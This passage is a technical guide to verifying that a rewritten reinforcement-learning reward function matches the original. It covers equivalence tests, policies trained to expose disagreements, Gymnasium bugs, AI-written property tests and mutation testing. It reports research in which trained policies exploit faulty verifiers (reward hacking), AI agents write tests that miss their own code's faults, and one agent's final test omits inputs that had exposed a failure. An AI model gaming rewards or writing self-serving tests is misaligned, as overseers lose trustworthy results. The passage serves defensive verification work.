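Running the original on every step also gives up the speed the rewrite was meant to provide. Once the rewrite has matched the original for a while, the engineer can train on the rewrite's reward and use the original only to check a random sample. Suppose the original takes 10 milliseconds per rollout and the rewrite takes 0.1. Checking 1% of rollouts adds an average of 0.1 milliseconds per rollout, so scoring is still 50 times faster than with the original alone. The sample should consist of whole rollouts, because skipping individual steps would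 leave the original's flags out of date.

Training a policy on the rewrite's reward makes the test stronger, because the policy can learn to exploit the rewrite's mistakes only if the rewrite supplies its reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind with deliberately worsened verifiers. They trained a language model to cite the details of a request that explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked it. An exact verifier added points for relevant details and deducted points for irrelevant ones. It scored every rollout, but in most runs a faulty verifier supplied the reward used for training.

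One faulty verifier lacked the penalty for irrelevant details, which a careless simplification might drop. The policy trained on it learned to cite more details, relevant or not. By the end of training, it scored 0.974 on new requests under the faulty verifier, while its score under the exact verifier had fallen from 0.731 to 0.692. Policies trained on the exact verifier reached 0.838 and 0.905 and cited fewer than four details on average. Training on the original code would therefore have produced fewer and fewer of the padded explanations that reveal the fault.

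Some mismatches did no measurable harm to the trained policies. Deleting one access rule from the verifier changed up to 10% of all possible decisions, yet policies trained with a rule missing scored 0.875 and 0.840 on the exact verifier, about the same as those trained without the fault. The faulty verifier gave wrong scores but still mostly ranked the better explanation higher, and the training method depended mainly on the ranking. Mismatches therefore show that a rewrite is wrong, but their number doesn't reliably predict how much harm training on it would do.

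### Training on each version and scoring under the other

An engineer can measure that damage directly by training one policy on the original and another on the rewrite, then scoring both policies with both versions. This requires at least two training runs, but it can reveal errors in either direction.

Rollouts of the policy trained on the rewrite tend to reveal behaviour that the rewrite scores too high. They can miss a useful task that the rewrite scores too low, because the policy may avoid that task. The policy trained on the original still does the task, so scoring its rollouts with the rewrite exposes the error.

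When only the reward code has changed, both versions can score the same rollouts, so any difference in their scores is not due to chance. When the simulator has changed too, each version produces its own rollouts and the returns vary by chance. The engineer then needs a statistical test to decide whether the average returns are close enough.

An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool because it looks for evidence of a difference. With few or noisy measurements it will usually find none, even if the difference is large. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend a procedure called two one-sided tests, or TOST. The engineer first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. One test tries to rule out a true difference of m or more, and the other tries to rule out −m or less. The two versions count as equivalent only if both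 tests succeed, which for the usual t-tests means

|d| + t · SE < m

Here d is the observed difference between the averages, SE is its standard error, and t is a constant of about 1.8 for ten pairs of measurements at the usual 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin.

Karten and colleagues say that they used TOST for policy transfer, with ten policies trained in each version, and that every environment passed. The gaps below are between a group's average score in the port and its average in the reference version:

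| Environment | Gap, policies trained in the reference | Gap, policies trained in the port | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong (return) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 9 | 107 | 100 |
| EmuRust (return) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| PokeJAX (win rate) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| TCGJax (win rate) | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

One of the HalfCheetah results can't be right as stated. Policies trained in the port averaged 1,026 in the port and 1,133 in MJX, the existing GPU simulator that served as the reference. The difference of 107 is larger than the margin of 100, and the standard error can only increase the left side of the formula. Pairing each policy's two scores could reduce the standard error but not the difference.

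The May 2026 revision contains a possible explanation. Its main text describes TOST, but its step-by-step algorithm stops once the gap is "not statistically significant", which is the ordinary test. HalfCheetah passes that test easily because the scores varied so much between policies that, without pairing, the standard error is about 268, far larger than the gap of 107. If this is how HalfCheetah passed, the result means only that ten policies were too few to detect a difference.

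The port may still be correct, since it matched the reference within a small tolerance in 100 episodes. But the average returns don't establish that the two versions are equivalent at the stated margin. The unpaired standard errors are so large that the HalfCheetah policies trained in MJX and both groups of TCGJax policies could pass the equivalence test only if it used paired scores.

Transfer results also leave open whether training in the port produces equally good policies. When tested in MJX, policies trained in MJX averaged 1,389 and those trained in the port averaged 1,133. That gap of 256 could also be due to chance, since its 90% interval runs from about −160 to 670. Because the policies were trained separately, pairing can't reduce the noise. With a standard deviation of about 600, an engineer would need roughly 200 training runs in each version for the interval to fall within ±100,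 even if the observed gap were zero. For PokeJAX, policies trained in the port won 41% of their battles and those trained in the original won 31%. Each group's win rate was the same in both simulators, so something about the training must have differed, but the table doesn't show whether it was the simulator or something else, such as the amount of practice.

### Equal averages can hide opposite differences

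Even a correct TOST result applies only to averages. Suppose a rewrite adds 300 to the return of half the policies tested and subtracts 300 from the rest. With 100 policies, the average difference is zero and its 90% confidence interval is about ±50. The rewrite passes if the equivalence margin is ±100, although it has changed every policy's return by 300.

Differences can also cancel within one rollout. Suppose a rewrite wrongly adds 0.1 for every left turn and subtracts 0.1 for every right turn. A delivery robot that turns equally often in each direction gets the same return under both versions. But training on the rewrite encourages the robot to make left turns, and it could end up driving in circles.

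Comparing the rewards step by step reveals both problems and needs no extra rollouts. If the simulators differ, the engineer can run both reward functions on the states from one of them. Reporting the average absolute difference between the rewards alongside the difference in average return also helps.

### Training a policy to find disagreements

The methods so far find a disagreement only if a policy reaches it while doing something else. An engineer can instead train a policy that earns its reward by making the two versions disagree. Nie, Brunskill and Piech (2021), in *Play to Grade*, proposed this for marking games written by students. They measured the difference between a correct game and a student's game as

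d(s, a) = α|R(s, a) − R′(s, a)| + β‖T(s, a) − T′(s, a)‖

R and R′ are the rewards that the two games give for action a in state s, T and T′ are the states that follow, and α and β weight the two parts of d. The policy gets a reward of 1 whenever d is above a threshold. If only the reward code has changed, the second part is zero.

Nie and colleagues couldn't put the correct game into any state they liked, so they trained a neural network to predict how it would behave. They tested the approach on a driving game with bugs in a few small areas. When the car drove at random, their main method recognised 80% of the buggy states. After one round of training the car to look for differences, the method recognised all of them. An engineer with both versions of the reward code has an easier task, because they can compute the reward difference directly.

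Nie and colleagues also tried a policy trained only to win at Bounce, a student version of Pong. It helped them correctly classify about 94% of 1,000 sampled student programs as working or broken, compared with 68–74% for a method that read the code. This worked because most Bounce bugs occur near the goal. They note that a policy trained to win would miss bugs that appear only when the player loses.

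Training a policy on the rewrite's reward minus the original's can find behaviour that the rewrite rewards too much, and reversing the subtraction can find behaviour that it rewards too little. If the first policy's return is 50 higher under the rewrite than under the original, the engineer knows that the rewrite's errors can raise a policy's return by at least 50. If the return is no higher, training may have failed to find behaviour that the rewrite rewards too much.

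Training a policy to find disagreements is likely to fail when the two versions agree almost everywhere, because the policy then gets no reward to learn from. Starting from a policy that already performs the task helps, since it can reach states late in the task, such as a cup held over a shelf. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes another remedy. Its method searches for events, such as failures, that occur in one simulator but not in another. If the event doesn't occur in the first simulator, the search gets a penalty that grows with how far the event was from happening, so the search can improve before its first success. For reward code, the penalty could be based on the distance to a bonus's threshold.

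*Adaptive Stress Testing* also gives more reward to likely sequences of events, which makes the search less likely to rely on freak accidents. A similar adjustment for reward code would penalise behaviour that differs too much from that of an ordinary trained policy.

The reward for finding disagreements should also favour the ones that matter. *DRLGENCERT* (2018) trained a system to produce security certificates on which several checking programs disagreed, with a reward of 100 for a disagreement and −1 otherwise. One definition of disagreement produced more of them, but in many of them every program rejected the certificate and only the reasons differed. Cases where one program accepted a certificate that another rejected were more useful.

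*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find text that learned reward models score differently. It warns that the models may all give a text a high score and disagree only about how high. For a verifier, the simplest solution is to reward the policy only when the rewrite accepts an answer that the original rejects, and to run a separate search for answers that only the original accepts.

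### Repeating the comparison as training continues

A stronger policy may reach new states, so passing before training isn't enough. Karten and colleagues recommend rerunning their transfer test as better policies become available.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the result can change within one run. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training iterations, they had three stronger models also check the policy's answers to 300 test questions. They then measured how often all three rejected a criterion that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint.

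On medical questions, the share rose from 39% at the first check to 65% by the end of training, and on science questions it rose from 63% to 75%. With a better verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The weak verifier was not a rewrite of the stronger ones, and the three models can be wrong too. But the weak verifier didn't change during training, so the rise came from changes in the policy's answers.

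Comparisons that need little compute can run at every checkpoint, while policy transfer and searches for disagreements can run only after larger changes in the policy. A sudden rise in reward is a good reason to run these two tests earlier. Keeping the checkpoints also reduces how much training has to be repeated if a disagreement is found late. If the two versions agree at iteration 275 and disagree at iteration 300, the engineer can fix the rewrite and rescore the earlier rollouts with it. If the scores still match the original's, training can resume from iteration 275 instead of starting again.

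## What does agreement leave unproved, and how can the test itself be checked?

Even on the inputs it covers, a comparison shows only that the rewrite matches the original. If the original computes a wrong reward, a faithful rewrite computes the same wrong reward and passes the test.

The Farama Foundation's *Reward Wrappers* page records a fault of this kind in NormalizeReward, a wrapper that sits between an environment and the training algorithm. It divides each reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, computed part of that estimate wrongly from version 0.25 until the maintainers corrected it in version 0.27. A port of the faulty code would have copied the error and passed a comparison with the original.

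Besides rules taken from the documentation, a few cases worked by hand can reveal a fault that the rewrite copied from the original. Comparing the two versions would miss such a fault, however many inputs are used. For example, NormalizeReward keeps a running total, which it multiplies by γ before adding each new reward. With γ = 0.99 and three rewards of 1, the total should be 1, then 1.99, then 2.9701.

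### Declaring intended changes

An intended change can hide an unintended one. Besides changing the healthy bonus, version 5 of Ant changed the penalty for contact forces. According to the Gymnasium documentation, version 4 subtracted this penalty from the reward only if the user turned on a setting that was off by default, while version 5 always subtracts it. If a test generates contact forces, the two versions therefore return different rewards on nearly every input, and an engineer could easily overlook the few differences that come from the bonus.

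As with the healthy bonus, the engineer can write the intended change into the test:

```python
declared = 0.0005 * sum(min(max(f, -1), 1) ** 2 for f in forces)
assert abs(new - (old - declared)) <= 0.001
```

The declared formula should come from the documentation or from the person who wanted the change. If the engineer copies it from the rewrite, the test compares the rewrite's formula with itself. A separate test should check the new behaviour against values calculated by hand. For example, a single force of 0.5 should give a penalty of 0.000125, and a single force of 20 should give a penalty of 0.0005 because of the clipping.

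Some intended changes leave every reward unchanged. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* explain that CarRacing moved from version 2 to version 3 because finishing the track now terminates the episode instead of truncating it. Many training algorithms add an estimate of future reward when an episode is truncated but not when it terminates, so identical rewards can still produce different policies.

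### What matching rewards leave out

Reward code can return the right number on every call in a test and still behave differently during training, for example because of hidden state. In April 2026, the Gymnasium maintainers changed the batch version of NormalizeReward to match the single-environment version, but the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.vector.stateful_reward* still documents a difference. When a time limit cuts off an episode, the single-environment version carries its running total into the next episode, while the batch version restarts from zero under some reset settings.

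Suppose every reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. At the end of a long episode, the total is close to 100. On the first step of the next episode, it is still close to 100 in the single version but 1 in the batch version. Every later reward is scaled using the variance of these totals, so the two versions return different rewards from then on. A test that creates fresh copies for each example and runs one episode would find no difference. To detect it, the test needs at least two episodes, with the first ended by a time limit.

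Giving both versions the same noise prevents false alarms, but it leaves the code that draws the noise untested, which can hide faults between episodes. Lunar Lander, a Gymnasium task with optional wind, did not draw new wind at each reset until version 3, so its episodes were not independent. A test that supplied the wind itself would have passed despite this fault, but checking that consecutive episodes get different wind would have caught it.

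A correct reward function can still return the wrong reward if the environment calls it at the wrong time. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics library describe a setting in which the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. The environment moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the reward was always zero. Comparing two reward functions on generated positions and goals would not have revealed the error, which was in the code that called them.

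Reward code can also return the right total but write wrong information elsewhere. In version 4 of Ant, the record that accompanies each reward sometimes stored the contact cost under the torque cost's name. Its position fields were also one simulation step behind. A custom reward function that reads positions from that record calculates speed from old positions. The comparison should therefore include these records.

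### The contact cost that was always zero

The formula for Ant's contact cost was right, but the program around it supplied the wrong input. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* on GitHub, pratikac (2019) reported that the last 84 of the 111 numbers in Ant's observation, the contact forces, were always zero, even though the robot was standing on the ground. By default, version 2.0 of the physics simulator MuJoCo no longer ran the function that fills in these forces. The reward code still squared the forces and multiplied them by a weight, so the cost was always zero.

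Other users found the same problem in Humanoid, a task with a two-legged robot, and pointed out that the reward now depended on the simulator's version. Nearly three years later, *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported that 10 million steps of Ant with random actions had not produced a single nonzero contact force.

Version 4 of Humanoid and Ant had different problems with the contact cost. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, a bug made the cost always zero in that version. Ant's version 4 left the cost out by default, as described above. When it announced version 5, the Farama Foundation wrote that the cost had previously always been zero and that the code now calculates it correctly.

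Neither kind of comparison would have been enough for the older versions with the new simulator, because every force in the rollouts would be zero. On generated forces, the original formula and a faithful port would agree and be correct, but the reward used in training would still lack the penalty. On rollouts, a port that dropped the cost or reversed its sign would match the original on all 10 million steps.

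The two tests are much more useful together if the engineer logs the values that reach the reward code. For each input, the log can give the minimum, the maximum and the share of steps with a nonzero value. If the generator draws forces from −20 to 20 and the rollouts contain only zeros, one of them must be wrong. Logging each reward term in the same way would show a penalty that never applies.

### When one AI writes the rewrite and its test

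If one agent writes the rewrite, the input generator and the properties, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose the agent assumes that contact forces are never negative. It clips them to between 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, its generator draws forces from 0 to 20, and its property checks that a larger force never lowers the penalty. The rewrite passes every test, but forces in the simulator can also be negative, and the rewrite gives no penalty for those.

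Documentation can cause such a misunderstanding. The Farama Foundation's formula for Humanoid caps the squared forces at 10 before multiplying them by 0.0000005, but its list of settings applies the cap to the cost itself. The cost can therefore reach at most 0.000005 according to the formula, but 10 according to the list. Running the original would settle the question only if the forces were large enough, because the two readings differ by more than 0.001 only once the squared forces add up to just over 2,000.

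*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a model's own faulty code affects its tests. Five models wrote solutions to programming exercises, and the study kept wrong solutions that failed no more than half of the reference tests. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The models were mostly small and the faults were chosen to be hard to find, so the gap between the two detection rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

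Using the original to supply the expected answers removes much of this problem. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models scored up to 40% higher on tests they had written than on the real tests. When the models wrote only the inputs and correct solutions supplied the answers, the gap was at most 5%. Testing against the original is like the second case, so the agent's misunderstanding can no longer change the expected reward. But it can still lead the agent to write a generator that omits the inputs that would expose the error.

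It is therefore better to write the generator before the rewrite, in a session that has no access to the new code. Input ranges taken from recorded rollouts also help, because they don't depend on the agent's assumptions. Having a second model write the generator may help less than expected. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read an ambiguous specification the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a second version can still be useful even if its failures are not fully independent.

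### How reliable are AI-written property tests?

AI-written properties can find faults that a comparison can't. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 read Python code, worked out what the code should do and wrote Hypothesis tests. The agent tested that NumPy's function for drawing from the Wald distribution never returns a negative number. The function sometimes did, because of a rounding problem. A faithful port would have had the same bug, so its output would have matched the original's.

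The agent produced 984 bug reports across 100 packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50, drawn at random from the 80% that a model had scored highest, and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with the top score, 18 were real. A failed AI-written property is therefore worth investigating, but nearly half of such reports may be false alarms. The study doesn't show how many bugs the agent missed, so it gives no reason to trust code that passes.

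Many false alarms come from misunderstanding what the code is meant to do. The agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and reported a bug when it didn't. The function handles more than one calendar, so it can return a date that isn't a Sunday, and its maintainers said this was intended. According to the developers of Hypothesis, misunderstanding the property is the most fundamental way these tests fail. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) classified 100 invalid AI-written tests and found that 28 checked for behaviour the specification didn't require and 15 were based on a misreading of the function's logic. In reward code, a property such as "moving towards the goal always raises the reward" could be wrong for the same reason.

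In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including JAX, databases and compilers. Of 30 sampled test failures, only 9 were real faults. Maaz and colleagues sampled reports that the agent had already judged to be bugs, while this study sampled directly from the test failures, so the result isn't evidence that agents have got worse.

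The results were much better after a model had filtered the failures and the researchers had read and reproduced the remaining candidates. They filed 180 reports. Maintainers confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest were still pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 reports were for crashes or similar failures. The others were for wrong results, which are the main concern with reward code. An engineer who uses AI-written properties should therefore plan time to check failures.

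The finished tests can also miss failures that the agent found while working. In one PyTorch session, the agent found and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude. An engineer checking a rewrite should read the agent's report as well as run the tests.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents miss by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and having agents look for them with Hypothesis tests written from the documentation. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs on average, but it found every bug in only 67% of the problems. The percentage for reward code could be higher, because the benchmark was made harder by removing problems that two models had fully solved, or lower, because the benchmark includes only bugs that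 a property-based test could find.

About 62% of the sampled misses came from the generator. In half of these, the agent had filtered out the inputs that triggered the bug, and in the other half its range of values was too narrow. Reading the filters and ranges is therefore a quick way to improve an AI-written test.

Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% of the bugs when told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification, but only 39.3% when asked to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after finding one bug. The best single setup reliably found 86.8% of the bugs, and adding the tests that the same model wrote under the other instructions raised this to 95.1%.

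### Planting known changes

An engineer can measure how well a comparison detects faults by planting some in copies of the program and counting how many it catches. This is called mutation testing. Each altered copy is a mutant, and *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that make the tests fail.

Suppose this simplified port of Ant's reward has passed a comparison. Each row of `torques` has 8 numbers and each row of `forces` has 78:

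```python
def rewrite(height, speed, torques, forces):
    healthy = (height >= 0.2) & (height <= 1.0)
    torque_cost = 0.5 * jnp.sum(torques**2, axis=1)
    clipped = jnp.clip(forces, -1, 1)
    contact_cost = 0.0005 * jnp.sum(clipped**2, axis=1)
    return healthy + speed - torque_cost - contact_cost
```

The engineer makes one change at a time and reruns the comparison with the unchanged original. The table below is an illustration worked out from the code, not the result of an experiment. It assumes 100 examples per test, uniform draws and a tolerance of 0.001. The narrow and wide tests each use one robot. The narrow test uses heights from 0.65 to 0.85 metres and forces from −1 to 1, while the wide test uses heights from 0 to 1.5 metres and forces from −20 to 20. The full test adds batches of three different robots and the exact height limits.

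| Planted change | Narrow | Wide | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a sign: `- torque_cost` becomes `+ torque_cost` | caught | caught | caught |
| Move a threshold: `<= 1.0` becomes `<= 1.1` | missed | caught | caught |
| Drop the clip: `clipped = forces` | missed | caught | caught |
| Wrong axis: sum the torques of the whole batch | missed | missed | caught |
| Exclude the limit: `<= 1.0` becomes `< 1.0` | missed | missed | caught |
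| **Caught** | **1 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

Each miss points to something the generator lacks. With one robot, summing the whole batch gives the same answer as summing one row, so only a larger batch can reveal the wrong axis. "Caught" can also mean that a run is very likely, but not certain, to find the bug. The moved threshold matters only between 1.0 and 1.1 metres, which is one fifteenth of the wide range, so about one run in a thousand would miss it.

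Planted changes also test whether the tolerance is tight enough. Clipping limits the contact cost to 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039. If the tolerance were 0.05, the engineer could delete the whole cost and every test would still pass.

The score is meaningful only if the changes are well chosen. Replacing `clipped**2` with `jnp.minimum(forces**2, 1)` gives the same result for every force, so no test can catch it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) recommends leaving out duplicates and equivalent mutants like this one. Adding ten sign flips that any test would catch raises the score without improving the comparison.

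### Why one-line changes may be easier to catch than an AI's mistakes

Jing and colleagues cite earlier research in which catching mutants (planted changes) was correlated with catching real faults. But the correlation depends on the kind of fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple errors in arithmetic or logic and too few in algorithms or data structures, which are common in numerical code.

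A one-line change also leaves the rest of the program as it was. The engineer built the generator around that program's limits and branches, so the generated inputs are likely to reach the change. When an AI restructures code, it can add limits that appear nowhere in the original. For example, the new code might score robots in blocks of 1,024 to save memory and omit the torque cost after the first block. The full test would still catch all five planted changes, but it would miss this error because it would never reach the second block.

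If every planted change affects only a single call, catching them all doesn't show whether the test would catch mistakes in stored state, such as a flag that the rewrite never clears. Some planted changes should imitate structural errors a rewrite could introduce, such as keeping a running total across a reset, calculating the reward after moving the goal, or applying one robot's health check to the whole batch. The engineer can also set all contact forces to zero in the simulator to check whether the logs would expose a missing input.

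A language model can suggest changes that are harder to detect. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gave a model the existing tests and asked for changes that those tests would miss. The paper advises developers to treat the results as suggestions, because real projects usually have no reference version to confirm that a change is a fault. A rewrite has the original code as its reference, so the engineer can also ask the model for an input that exposes the change, then run the original and the changed rewrite on it. If the rewards differ, the change is a real fault and the test has a gap.

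### What to report with a pass

"All tests passed" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a comparison. The report should describe the generator, the number of inputs, the coverage, the tolerance and the planted changes that the test caught and missed. It should also name the number being compared and any intended changes. For the Ant port, an invented example could look like this:

```text
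Compared:         final reward passed to the trainer; episode endings
Generator:        heights 0 to 1.5 m, including 0.2 and 1.0 exactly;
                  forces -20 to 20; batches of 1, 3, 8 and 64;
                  two episodes in a row with a time limit between them
Inputs:           200,000 generated states, 47% unhealthy;
                  500 rollouts from each of 20 checkpoints
Coverage:         all branches in the original;
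                  each condition in the port both true and false
Tolerance:        0.00001 per step, 0.01 per episode
Intended changes: none
Planted changes:  17 of 18 caught
Missed:           torque cost omitted after the first 1,024 robots
```

Because the test missed this change, the engineer needs to add a batch of more than 1,024 robots and rerun the comparison before training at that size.
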